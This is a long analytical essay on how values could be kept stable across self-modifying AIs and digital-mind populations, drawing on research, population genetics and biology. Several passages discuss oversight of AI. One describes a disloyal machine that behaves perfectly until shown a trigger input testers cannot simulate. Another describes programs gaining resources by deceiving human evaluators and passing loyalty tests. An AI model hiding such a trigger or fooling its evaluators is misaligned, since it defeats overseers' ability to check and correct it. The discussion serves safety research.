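When members change their values by learning, without competition between them, the population's average value changes by the average of their individual changes. This can happen quickly. In a population of 90 keepers and 10 defectors, a persuasive argument that converts 30 keepers cuts their share from 90% to 60% at once. If the defectors relied on growing 10% faster instead, they would need 19 generations to cause the same drop.

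A majority vote among copies can't correct a change in values caused by reading an argument, because copies that read the same argument may all change in the same direction.

### A billion changes

Suppose each change to a mind has a probability $p$ of spoiling its values, independently of the other changes, and nothing ever repairs the damage. The probability that its values survive $n$ changes is

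$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For a billion changes, this gives:

| Risk per change | Chance that values survive a billion changes | Changes until survival is a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | about 1 in $10^{434}$ | 693,000 |
| one in a billion | 37% | 693 million |
| one in ten billion | 90% | 6.9 billion |
| one in a trillion | 99.9% | 693 billion |

At one change per day, a billion changes take about 2.7 million years. At one per second, they take 32 years.

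In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is "guaranteed" to go wrong over a billion successive self-modifications, because each one carries a separate risk. He thinks an AI that proves its changes correct has some chance of working if its builders get everything else right, and that other AIs have effectively none.

The word "guaranteed" is too strong unless the risk stays roughly constant. A machine might use some of its early changes to become better at checking later ones. If the first change has a 1% risk and each later change has half the risk of the one before, the total chance of failure stays below 2%, however many changes follow. Even if the risk falls much more slowly, so that the $n$th change has a risk of 1% divided by $n$, the values have about an 81% chance of surviving a billion changes, although they would still be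 lost eventually. The calculation also assumes that damage is permanent, which needn't be true of a machine that keeps a copy of its earlier self.

### Proof and testing

Tomasik agrees that machines would have a strong incentive to preserve their goals. He cites Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goals so that it enjoys burning them. The original agent would go to great lengths to prevent this, because its future self would destroy the books it now wants to protect. Tomasik also compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball rolling at random may eventually fall in, and then it stays until something knocks it out.

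He nevertheless doubts that machines could prove their changes are safe. He thinks AGI will most plausibly come from learning systems, which are often impossible to interpret, and he suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the less anyone can prove about it. A machine also has to approve any successor it designs, even one smarter than itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of safe AI, treats this as part of a problem it calls Vingean reflection.

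A proof also needs a precise statement of the goal, but AGI might be a society of interacting parts that pursue their own ends, with no explicit overall goal. Human brains work somewhat like this, as collections of competing impulses. A world government could try to give every agent the same explicit goal. Tomasik thinks this would be easier than it was for past totalitarian states, because the government could edit rebellious impulses out of a digital mind's code. But goals that are easy to edit could also change much faster if nobody works hard to preserve them. Competing machines might also skip careful checks so they can improve themselves sooner.

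Engineers who build self-improving machines mostly rely on testing. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, calls it impractical to require a machine to prove that each change is beneficial before allowing it. It recommends measuring a robot's behaviour repeatedly throughout its life instead.

Testing can't easily show that risks are as low as the table requires. To be 95% confident that the probability of a failure is below $p$, testers need about $3/p$ tests without a failure, or three trillion tests for a probability of one in a trillion. A million copies of a mind could do this in about 35 days at one test per second each, which is an advantage over humans. But each change to the mind would need another 35 days of testing, and the tests only cover situations that the testers thought to include.

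In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) has a less strict aim. He wants machines that can upgrade themselves in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen, while keeping certain critical features fixed or at least changing their goals only moderately. Limiting the size of each change would not be enough by itself, and something would also have to pull the goals back towards where they started. A billion small steps in random directions typically end over 30,000 step lengths from the start, and a billion steps in the same direction end a billion step lengths away.

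### Why a machine's goals might drift less than a person's

Forethought thinks an institution could provide that pull. It first considers why human goals change. People want different things when they are starving, as they age, when others pressure them, and when they learn a fact or hear a new argument. Much of this change was probably useful to our ancestors, because the desires that best led to reproduction depended on a person's age, health and company.

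A machine might not need such flexibility. If its builders could give it an explicit goal that almost exactly matched what its training rewards, shifting goals would give it little advantage in training. Builders who understood how training forms goals could also remove some of the causes of drift.

But a machine still has to learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals were a separate component, like a formula the rest of the mind consults, learning might not change them. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so almost anything a person learns could affect them. The same might be true of an AGI's values. Forethought finds it plausible that machines' values would drift exceptionally rarely, but it doesn't rely on this. It asks how an institution could stay the same even if its individual machines sometimes changed.

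The institution in this scenario already dominates the world, which makes the engineering easier. Its machines wouldn't have to be smarter than people or compete with less carefully built rivals, and the institution could spend enormous amounts of time inspecting each one. A developer racing against others could not take most of the precautions described below.

### Checking minds against their earlier versions

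Frequent resets to a tested state work well for short tasks. A machine that works on a long project needs to remember what it has learned, so Forethought proposes that less experienced machines supervise it.

Its main example is research. For each skill that a field requires, experimenters would look for the smallest change to a trusted machine that gives it the skill, and then test the result. A researcher might have to think about a topic for a long time, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every insight or design. These supervisors would need to notice anything that could be catastrophic, but wouldn't need to understand everything the researcher did.

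Supervision can greatly reduce the risk if the supervisors' failures are independent of the researcher's. Suppose one change in a million spoils a researcher's values and the supervisors miss one such case in a million. Then one change in a trillion does lasting damage, and the chance of getting through a billion changes without lasting damage is 99.9%. But if one in a thousand of these harmful changes results from an argument that also persuades every supervisor, about one change in a billion does lasting damage, and the chance falls to 37%. Adding supervisors who find the same arguments persuasive doesn't raise it.

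Forethought recognises that testers' own values might drift after they see the information that changed the machine they are testing. If even a few unaffected testers raised the alarm, the institution could reset everyone involved. Supervisors could also use transparency tools, which show what happens inside a machine's mind, to detect a change in its goals without learning what caused it.

These tools matter because a disloyal machine could wait for a situation that its testers can't simulate. For example, nobody can feasibly find the two prime factors of certain very large numbers, but any computer can check them by multiplication. A machine could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of such a number, and no ordinary test would reveal this. Forethought suggests closely supervising a machine whenever it meets such an input. It thinks an institution willing to give up a lot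 for transparency would more likely than not be able to build AGI that it understands well, though it admits significant uncertainty about how interpretable such systems will be.

If the machines are conscious, an institution that constantly resets and interrogates them might itself be a moral catastrophe. Forethought replies that the treatment might be harmless for some kinds of minds, and that unscrupulous people might do it anyway.

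### Deciding what counts as drift

When a new dilemma arises, the institution could start up a stored mind in its original state and ask it to judge. It needs to learn only what bears on the case, so its values have few chances to drift. But if the world has changed a great deal, learning even that much might take a long time, and different summaries of the same facts might lead to different verdicts.

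Forethought gives three reasons to suspect that a judge has drifted and not just learned something. The judge may contradict a value that its original stated clearly. A less informed copy, given an accurate summary of what the judge now wants, may conclude that the judge has abandoned a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the judge's verdict may depend on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. The institution could test for the last problem by starting many copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and letting them discuss their disagreements.

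If the disagreements persisted, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep its machines away from the troublesome argument in future. It could even ban philosophy, or stop all technological and social progress so that no new dilemmas arose. Forethought doesn't recommend these measures, but they show that even incoherent values could last if nobody examined them. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

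That estimate seems reasonable for an institution willing to stop thinking, but it is harder to accept for one that wants to keep learning, because the tests don't distinguish moral progress from corruption. If abolitionists in 1850 had restored a slaveholder's mind from 1750 to check their values, the slaveholder would have reported serious drift. Forethought acknowledges that its methods would also block changes that come from reflection, which it hopes many people would want. It adds that if reflective institutions all tended towards the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve a wide variety of values.

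### Agents cut off from outside

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) seems to contradict Forethought's optimism. It argues from theory and experiments that a society of AI agents can't keep evolving itself, stay completely isolated and remain as safe as before, all at once. It treats safety as information about human values that the agents carry, and concludes that this information inevitably decays as an isolated society changes itself. It proposes feedback from the outside world, structured oversight and mechanisms that counter the decay.

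The underlying worry is easy to illustrate. Suppose each generation learns a yes-or-no rule from the one before and gets it backwards 1% of the time. The 100th generation has the rule right with a probability of

$$\frac{1+0.98^{100}}{2} \approx 57\%$$

which is barely better than guessing. But if every generation learns the rule from an exact record of the original, 99% of them get it right, no matter how much time has passed. The society could be completely cut off from humans in both cases.

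A well-kept archive can therefore replace much of the outside feedback, if the agents keep consulting it and can't rewrite it. Forethought's institution also gives up some self-evolution, since it resets its machines and lets earlier versions veto what later ones do. The two positions are compatible if the trilemma allows a society to keep its values by changing less. This would not reassure a society that wanted its agents to redesign themselves without limit.

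### Programs that design their successors

Harris uses a mathematical model to ask where unlimited redesign would lead. DNA mutations are roughly reversible, but in his model no line of descent returns to an earlier design, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. People control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power it gets for its descendants, but they can't control which successors it proposes.

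One result is that fitness doesn't have to increase, because a program might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation. A mediocre program can therefore beat an excellent one if its descendants are better.

Reliable transmission can therefore matter more than rapid growth. Suppose defectors leave 1.1 successors each, but 10% of those successors return to the keepers' value. Each defector then leaves 0.99 defectors on average, so keepers who each leave one exact copy eventually take over. Harris describes a similar effect in biology, called survival of the flattest, in which organisms with moderate fitness outcompete fitter ones whose offspring are easily harmed by mutation.

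His main theorem also assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only copies itself. If fitness has an upper limit, locked copies come to make up almost the whole population, and average fitness approaches the highest level that any reachable design can attain. Selection could therefore spread exact copying without anyone imposing it. The population may not settle on one design, though, because slightly fitter ones can keep appearing and leaving locked copies of their own. Selection also favors the designs that attract the most computing power, whatever their values.

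Harris also considers programs that gain resources partly through real ability and partly by deceiving human evaluators. If the effects of ability and deception add together and the two traits evolve independently, the theorem implies that both rise to their highest reachable levels. He suggests using automated tests to award resources. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but they would no longer gain by fooling people.

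This is a problem for Forethought's loyalty tests. If passing a test decides which machines the institution copies, a machine that fools the testers does as well as a loyal one. The institution would have to catch deceivers faster than its tests led it to copy them. The seriousness of the problem depends on details the model omits. Harris's programs don't communicate, borrow code from one another or respond to what people do, and real deception might require the same abilities as useful work. He calls his conclusions provisional, and they rest on proofs about a simplified world, not on observations of AI systems.

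### Experiments with language models

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) observed some of these effects in working software. Each of his small models produces a text that he calls its genome. A computer runs the text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to repeat the text. A mistake in a model's output becomes a mutation that its successor may inherit.

He followed three lines of descent, each carrying different extra content. The first carried a short story that no program ever read. The second carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, which its models could recall but did not benefit from. The third carried instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and in that line the models with the best instructions became the parents of the next generation.

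| Extra content | Did selection act on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Not on its meaning | After 300 steps it had shrunk from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, and its meaning had moved steadily away from the original |
| 100 facts | No | After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 of the questions instead of all 100 |
| Game instructions | Yes | The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps |

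Even the third line lost features that selection did not act on. One mutation doubled the computation a copy required, and another damaged the part of the program that produced new variations of the game instructions.

Hintze concludes that whatever selection ignores will drift. This complicates a plan to preserve values by ending selection, because selection sometimes holds a trait in place. A civilisation that ended selection would need error correction or regular checks to hold its values in place instead. However, the evidence comes from only one lineage of each kind, and the changes in the story weren't purely drift. Selection in that lineage favoured copying that used fewer resources, and two deletions that shortened the story reduced the resources needed for every later copy.

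In another experiment, models copied their numerical weights directly and used a line of their own code to add random mutations. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The models' average scores at the block game stalled at 57% to 60%. At the highest rate most populations died out, but 12 survived by disabling the line that caused the mutations. From then on they made perfect copies, much like the locked programs in Harris's theorem. Perfect copying spread because none of a perfect copier's offspring had fatal mutations. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which an unchanged copy counted as a failure, all died out.

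These populations stopped their own evolution without any outside authority, but while they were still playing the game badly. They also couldn't learn, so the problem of preserving values in a mind that learns didn't arise.

The experiment closest to that problem used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters. Hintze had this model generate text and train a successor from scratch on it. After two billion tokens, or pieces of words, the successor could copy the genome almost perfectly, but it recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. One extrapolation suggests that this share would never exceed about 41%, but the data fit steady improvement equally well.

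There was only one parent and one successor, so no selection was involved, but the losses still had a pattern. The successor kept more of the facts that its parent was surest of, and it agreed with its parent less on texts unlike those the parent usually wrote. If values passed from machine to machine in this way, the ones that apply only in rare situations, such as how to treat a defeated enemy, might be among the first lost. However, Hintze measured knowledge rather than values and followed only one generation. A civilisation that cared about accuracy could avoid this kind of loss by copying the weights exactly.

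Experiments on this scale can show how inherited content gets lost, but they provide very little evidence of how often an advanced mind would lose its values. By the rule for testing, even 5,000 generations without a failure would show only that the risk was below about 0.06% per generation. That limit is hundreds of millions of times too high for a mind that must survive a billion changes. Hintze also didn't test the arrangement most like a mind that learns, in which a model copies its weights exactly, trains the copy further on a collection of texts, and passes on the texts as well.

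## Removing selection by changing what succeeds

In Hintze's experiments, selection preserved the game instructions while other content decayed. A civilisation could likewise use selection to preserve its values. It would let agents differ in their values and in how fast they grow, but change their circumstances so that agents with the wrong values no longer grow faster. In the Price equation, this changes the correlation between values and fitness without changing the other two factors.

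### Bans, taxes and subsidies

Bostrom argues that such a policy would not amount to propping up the weak, because the way a society works already helps determine who is weak. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes all affect how many successors an agent can leave. An upload that never rests may do well where employers pay for every extra hour, and badly where the government taxes those hours steeply.

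The crudest policy would be to ban unwanted kinds of agent, such as minds that outsource most of their faculties. But in Bostrom's scenario outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a ban would be expensive. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their faculties together. People would still outsource the tasks where they gained most from it, and the government could set the tax high enough for the subsidised minds to thrive. He would ban only the most dangerous types.

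He doesn't want to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent. Most other species are no threat to humans and some are useful, and the same could be true of unconscious robots that own property. The dangerous agents are those that would shrink the total room available to eudaemonic ones.

A tax addresses some of Bostrom's three worries about a free market (theft, changing values and the public-good problem) better than others. Stopping theft takes enforcement. He suggests "safety pacts" to guard against changing values. In these, an upload gives trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse changes that the original upload would have rejected beforehand.

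A tax solves the public-good problem. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to know that eudaemonic agents will exist in the distant future, and that securing this costs $10 million. Together they value it at ten times its cost. But if one of them gives a dollar, the benefit to her is worth a thousandth of a cent, so she keeps the dollar. A tax of $10 each leaves everyone better off.

### Setting the levy

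In the original population, 90 keepers leave one successor each and 10 defectors leave 1.1. Suppose a government takes a fraction $t$ of the resources that defectors would turn into successors, and spends it on something that helps neither side. The two sides grow equally if

$$1.1(1-t) = 1$$

which gives $t = 1/11$, or about 9.1%. The government could also give the proceeds to the keepers, and this makes a surprising difference when the levy is slightly too low.

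| Levy on defectors | Result if the proceeds help neither side | Result if the proceeds go to keepers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keepers in the minority after 50 generations | Keepers settle at 55% |
| 8% | Keepers in the minority after 185 generations | Keepers settle at 88% |
| 9% | Keepers in the minority after 2,199 generations | Keepers settle at 99% |
| 9.1% (exactly 1/11) | Keepers stay at 90% | Keepers approach 100% |
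| 10% | Defectors below 1% after 239 generations | Keepers approach 100% |

If the levy's proceeds help neither side, any shortfall in it compounds each generation until the keepers are a tiny minority. To keep them in the majority for a million years, at 25 years per generation, a government would have to set the levy within about 0.005 of a percentage point of the right level, or set it too high.

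If the keepers receive the proceeds, the proportions of keepers and defectors stabilize. When keepers become rarer, more defectors are paying the levy and fewer keepers are splitting the money, so each keeper gets more. The proportions stop changing once a keeper's one successor plus her subsidy equals what a defector has left after the levy. Keepers then make up $11t$ of the population, up to a maximum of 100%.

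A levy of 8.2% therefore holds the keepers at 90%. Without a levy, the same fraction of defectors' successors had to return to the keepers' value to keep the share at 90%. The figures match because moving one successor's worth of resources between the sides changes the shares as much as one successor switching sides. With the levy, the whole population also grows by 1% per generation, or 2.7-fold over 100 generations. A ban on the defectors' extra growth would have kept the population at 100, so the example supports Bostrom's preference for taxes over bans.

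The levy works only if the keepers spend the subsidy on successors, even though their duty would suggest giving it away, and if the government knows who the defectors are. Suppose the 9.1% levy is in force, but one of the 100 agents is a defector who passes for a keeper and whose successors inherit this ability. Even if that line never collects a subsidy, it becomes the majority after 49 generations, as a single lapsed line did before, and the levy has then selected for tax evasion.

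Bostrom proposes taxing an activity such as outsourcing, which makes evasion harder because officials can observe what agents do more easily than what they value. But if the tax persuaded every defector to live like a keeper, the two groups would grow at the same rate and selection would again have no effect on their values. The defectors would keep their preferences and act on them if the tax ever lapsed.

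### Why neutrality isn't enough

Random drift remains even when growth doesn't depend on values. In a closed population of constant size, if those who keep the original values start at 90% of the population, they still have a 10% chance of eventually dying out.

This can take a very long time. If luck alone decides who the parents of each new generation are, a standard approximation in population genetics puts the average wait until one side is gone at

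$$-2N\left[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

generations, where $N$ is the size of the population and $p$ is the keepers' starting share. With 100 agents and a share of 90%, that is about 65 generations. With a billion agents it is 650 million, which is longer than the age of the universe at 25 years per generation but under two million years at one day.

How much luck changes a population's values depends on how many agents pass on their values independently. If a billion people got all their values from 100 churches or 100 software companies, luck in which of these survived would have roughly the same effect as in a population of 100.

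A small advantage for the keepers is much safer than neutrality. If they grow faster by a fraction $s$ per generation, the chance that they die out is approximately

$$\frac{e^{-2Nsp}-e^{-2Ns}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

For keepers who start at 90%, this gives:

| Keepers' growth compared with defectors' | Chance that keepers die out, 100 agents | Chance that keepers die out, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% slower | 21% | 86% |
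| Equal | 10% | 10% |
| 1% faster | 3.5% | about 1 in 76 million |

An advantage also repairs lapses, which neutrality allows to pile up. Without selection, a 1% lapse rate eventually cost the keepers their majority. If keepers instead leave 1.1 successors for every one that a defector leaves, the same lapse rate $u$ brings the defectors' share to

$$\frac{u(1+s)}{s} = \frac{0.01\times1.1}{0.1} = 11\%$$

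and it stays there. If only one successor in a million lapsed, defectors would make up about 11 in a million.

In biology, stabilising selection favours a population's usual type and weeds out departures in either direction. A leisure subsidy meant to preserve present values has to do the same, so the payment must be highest at the amount of leisure people want to preserve and smaller above and below it. If the government instead pays agents more the more leisure they take, it favours agents who do less and less, and the population moves away from its present values just as surely as it would under competition for output.

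So a civilisation that wants to protect its values should aim to control selection rather than eliminate it, and err on the side of favouring the values it wants.

### How bodies and colonies suppress competition

Biology offers some evidence that this kind of control is possible. An animal's cells descend from single-celled ancestors that lived and reproduced on their own, yet selection within the body for the fastest-dividing cells is mostly limited. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) reviews two features of development that help explain why.

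Many animals start life as a single cell. If 10% of a parent's reproductive cells carry a selfish mutation and each offspring grows from one cell, one offspring in ten consists entirely of mutant cells and the other nine have none. The mutants then have no cooperative neighbours to exploit, and a body made of them competes badly with the others. If each offspring instead grew from 100 randomly chosen cells, only about one in 38,000 would be free of mutants, and the selfish cells could go on exploiting the rest over many generations. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* adds that organisms whose cells can't live alone have evolved only in groups that form by cell division, never in groups of separate cells that come together.

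Many animals also have a separate germ line, the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm. The roundworm *C. elegans* sets it apart after four cell divisions, and humans do so within weeks of fertilisation. When experimenters removed the cells that would have become the germ line from 16-cell sea urchin embryos, the animals developed normally but had no eggs or sperm. In animals with a separate germ line, a mutant skin cell can't pass its mutation to the next generation, however fast it divides.

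Genes compete within organisms too. Animals and plants usually carry two copies of each chromosome. When meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, is fair, each copy has an equal chance of being passed on. A gene then gains little from interfering with the other copy and spreads most if the whole organism leaves many offspring. Bourke (2023) argues in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that multicellular life could begin without conflict among cells only because earlier organisms had already controlled several such conflicts among genes.

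In honey bees, the controls act on whole animals. A female larva becomes a queen if workers raise her in a royal cell on royal jelly. Otherwise she becomes a worker, so her chances of reproducing depend largely on where she grows up. Workers can still lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers quickly remove these eggs.

Relatedness helps explain why workers do this. A worker shares 50% of her genes with her own sons and 25% with her brothers, the queen's sons. She shares 37.5% with another worker's son if the two workers have the same father, and 12.5% if they don't. If the queen mated equally with ten males, the average is 15%, well below the 25% she shares with a brother. A worker therefore gains most from laying her own eggs, but she also gains from destroying other workers' eggs. If all the workers act on this, hardly any of them reproduce, and the rule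 holds without anyone above them enforcing it.

### De-Darwinization

Godfrey-Smith calls what happened to the cells de-Darwinization, which is movement, over evolutionary time, away from the clearest cases of natural selection. In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, reviewed under the same title by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), being Darwinian is a matter of degree. How Darwinian a population is depends on how faithfully its members pass on their traits, how much they vary, how strongly they compete to reproduce, and how far their success depends on their own character, among other things.

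The cells in a body still vary, divide and pass on their traits, but they compete less than their free-living ancestors did. A germ cell can leave lasting descendants and a skin cell can't, mainly because of where the germ cell is, not because it is a better cell. This loosens the link between traits and success, as the levy does. As Dennett and colleagues note, when success depends very little on intrinsic character, selection is effectively random and the result is drift.

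Drift inside a body is tolerable because the body doesn't last and the next one starts from a single cell. Drift would be a bigger problem for a civilisation that meant to keep the same population going for millions of years. Godfrey-Smith's concept also covers only the weakening of selection among the parts. The stabilising selection that preserves a body's design comes mostly from competition with other bodies.

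### Where the controls fail

Cancer is the most familiar failure. Mutations let a cell escape the limits on its division, and its descendants spread at the expense of the body. About one person in five develops cancer in their lifetime. Since a body has some 30 trillion cells, that is roughly one failure per 150 trillion cells, and the rate is even lower if we count the cells that die and are replaced. This is an excellent record, but the body has to maintain it only for decades. If a civilisation's controls had a 20% chance of failing every 80 years, the chance that they would last a million years would be about 1 in $10^{1211}$.

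Cancer usually dies with its host, so it has no time to evolve anything very elaborate. Howe and colleagues describe exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, where cancer cells pass from one animal to another. The cancers in dogs have adapted to avoid the new host's defences. A digital defector that could copy itself to other computers would resemble these cancers more than ordinary ones.

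The germ line can fail too. As men age, mutations that make sperm-producing stem cells multiply faster become more common in their sperm, and these mutations cause developmental disorders in children who inherit them. In *Botryllus*, a colonial sea squirt, neighbouring colonies can fuse, and some strains then stop helping to build the shared body and survive only in its stem cells and reproductive organs.

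Selfish genetic elements spread by getting around fair inheritance. A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype, one such element, can pass it to more than 90% of his offspring instead of the half expected from normal meiosis. Females pass it to the usual half, so while it is rare, it leaves about 1.4 times as many copies as an ordinary chromosome and could spread even if it cut its carriers' offspring by a quarter. It doesn't take over because mice with two copies often die before birth or, if male, are sterile. Transposons, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places, have spread even further, and nearly half of human DNA is descended from them. Most of these copies no longer move, and people function well enough with them.

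Colonies of social insects can also break down. Bourke mentions conflicts over who produces the males that end with workers killing the queen.

Strict controls may not even be necessary. Many animals neither regularly develop from a single cell nor have a separate germ line. *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, buds off new animals made of many cells, and flatworm strains that reproduce only by splitting have lived in laboratories for decades without obvious harm. Howe and colleagues say that open conflict among cells appears rare even in animals where theory would allow it, though biologists have few data on such species. This might mean that looser controls would be enough for a civilisation, or that decades are too short for the damage to show.

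### Could a civilisation copy these controls?

Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024) infer in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* that, because well-functioning genomes, bodies and societies exist, some processes must resolve or reduce the conflicts inside them. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how often those processes work. Bourke points out that biologists can't observe the lineages that internal conflict drove extinct. Nobody knows how many of these there were for each lineage that survived.

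Those failures partly explain the successes. Selection among organisms favoured tumour-suppressing genes because organisms without good defences left fewer descendants. Slime mould cells gather from the surrounding soil to build a stalk and spores. In nature, selection between groups keeps down cells that cheat by contributing less to the stalk. When experimenters removed this pressure by making selection act within groups, the cheats spread. *Evolutionary Connectionism* adds that preventing parts from reproducing independently suppresses selection among them and may allow selection among the wholes they form.

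Unlike an ordinary organism, a singleton would have no rivals, leaving aside any that might exist elsewhere. It would have no ancestors whose controls had been tested against those of thousands of competitors, and no competitor would replace it if its own controls decayed. Tomasik also notes that cells carry out instructions in DNA they all share, while people inside a state keep competing for money, office and status. Exact copies of one AGI might be as alike as cells, but Bostrom's levy is meant for a population whose members want different things.

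The lack of ancestors may not matter much. Engineers can borrow the single-cell start and the germ line, which evolution produced by trial and error, and simulate the results before relying on them. For example, every few years they could replace all of an institution's machines with new ones made from one carefully checked copy. This would clear out lapses as a single-cell start does, but if the machines were conscious, it might also mean killing them all.

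Maintaining the levy looks harder, because it would still need officials, human or artificial, who want to collect it in its ten-thousandth century. A singleton could imitate selection between organisms by dividing itself into provinces, each with its own tax office, and rebuilding failed offices to match those that still worked. If each of 100 offices had a 1% chance of failing in a given century, independently of the others, they would almost never all fail together. But someone at the centre would have to decide which offices had failed, and if the centre itself failed, there would be no other centre to use as a model for rebuilding it.

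Honey bees suggest another way to enforce the levy, since their policing depends on each worker's interest in stopping the others. Agents who would each like an exemption might still prefer no exemptions to exemptions for everyone, and so report one another. This would be more reliable than depending on honest officials. It would fail if enough defectors could agree to exempt themselves as a group, which is much easier for agents who can talk, vote and sign treaties than for bees.

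## Removing differences in reproduction

To collect the levy, officials have to tell defectors from keepers, and even with a perfectly set levy, the shares can change by chance. A simpler rule would give every agent exactly one successor, whatever its values, so officials would only need to count successors. Another version would allow no deaths and no new agents. Under either rule, the keepers' share stays at 90% as long as values pass on unchanged.

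### Why equal numbers stop drift as well

The covariance in the Price equation normally uses the number of successors that agents actually leave. Gardner notes that biologists who want to exclude chance use the expected number instead. A well-set levy makes only the expected covariance zero, while equal reproduction makes the actual covariance zero in every generation.

Suppose each of the 100 agents can expect one successor, but by luck the 90 keepers leave 87 and the 10 defectors leave 13. The covariance is 0.87 − 0.9 = −0.03, and the keepers' share falls from 90% to 87% even though their values didn't affect how many successors they left. This can't happen if every agent leaves exactly one successor.

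Even if all agents leave the same number of successors on average, those whose numbers vary more tend to lose share, as *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) shows. If the defectors always leave 10 successors and the keepers leave either 80 or 100 with equal probability, the keepers end up with 88.9% or 90.9% of the population. The average is slightly less than the 90% they would have if they always left 90. Good luck for the keepers also enlarges the whole population and bad luck shrinks it, so 10 extra successors raise their share by less than 10 fewer lower it. In a large population the effect almost vanishes if each agent's luck is independent, but it persists if the same luck affects all the holders of a value together, as in this example.

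Equal reproduction also slows the damage from lapses. When one bacterial division in a million broke an engineered circuit and broken cells grew 10% faster, the broken cells took over after 121 generations. If all cells left equal numbers of descendants, the takeover would take about 693,000 generations, because broken cells would become more common only through new mutations.

However, equal reproduction would also mean that nothing removes the mutants. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues explain in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (2024) that selection normally keeps harmful mutations rare, and that microbes, invertebrates and plants generally decline when experimenters remove most of that selection. If those who kept the original values had a small reproductive advantage, defectors would remain a low, steady share of the population. Under equal reproduction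 defectors would accumulate, so the rule would have to be combined with very accurate copying.

### Copying faster than resources can grow

Limits on reproduction may be needed for uploads even though people in rich countries have few children. A copy of an upload is an adult immediately, so a population of uploads could double in days or less. A human couple can have only about one child a year, who takes some fifteen years to mature. Bostrom attributes the rise in incomes over the past two centuries partly to this slowness and partly to people's reluctance to have many children.

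Resources can't grow as fast as a population can copy itself. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain new resources only at a rate proportional to $t^2$, where $t$ is the time since it set out. Its total resources would grow as $t^3$, which is about 0.3% a year after a thousand years. A population that doubles every week grows more than four million billion-fold in a year. Unless someone limits it, copying continues until incomes are too low to pay for more copies.

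A welfare programme would only delay this. If a fund paid every upload a thousand times what it needed to survive, ten doublings of the upload population would reduce the payment to subsistence. At one doubling per week, that would take ten weeks, or less than two days longer if the economy doubled every year.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the same process from the employer's side. Firms could keep making digital minds until the wage of an additional one barely covered the cost of running it, and humans might be unable to live on that wage.

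A limit on total population would prevent the poverty but not the selection. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, and they expect economic pressure to make this common. If a civilisation of 100 minds replaced its ten least productive members with copies of the most productive every week, its population would never grow, but its values could change within months. To stop selection, the limit has to apply to each agent's successors.

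### Bonds, permits and shared votes

Shulman and Bostrom ask what governments would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Welfare systems would soon go bankrupt, so governments would probably restrict births. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or hand out permits by quota. If people could copy themselves, each person might have to share one vote with all her copies, so that nobody could win an election by making more of them. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

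These proposals are meant to protect public finances and elections, and most of them would not equalise reproduction. Bonds let the rich make more copies than the poor. If agents can sell their permits, the permits go to whoever most wants copies and can pay. Making copies share a vote removes one reason for copying but doesn't limit it. Only a quota of one permit each, which nobody can sell, comes close to equalising reproduction.

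Even that fails if some agents don't use their permits. If one keeper in ten declines to be copied while every defector accepts, the keepers become a minority after 21 generations. Exact equality therefore requires a minimum number of copies per agent as well as a maximum, so a government would have to copy agents who didn't want to be copied. Forced copying is much more intrusive than a limit, and Shulman and Bostrom don't propose it.

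In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that society must regulate AI reproduction. Otherwise, they warn, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run could override the values of existing governments and electorates. They also want to prevent firms and states from creating minds whose lives would be bad.

Enforcement would mean monitoring any hardware that could run such minds, including private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It could search a computer completely, report any crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. They concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

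### China's one-child policy

The largest attempt to limit human births was China's one-child policy, which began around 1980 and became a two-child limit in 2016. But from the mid-1980s, many provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and most ethnic minorities could have two or more. The demographer Gu Baochang and colleagues calculated in 2007 that about 35% of the population lived under a strict one-child rule and 54% under the rural rule. If every couple had complied, they would have averaged about 1.5 children.

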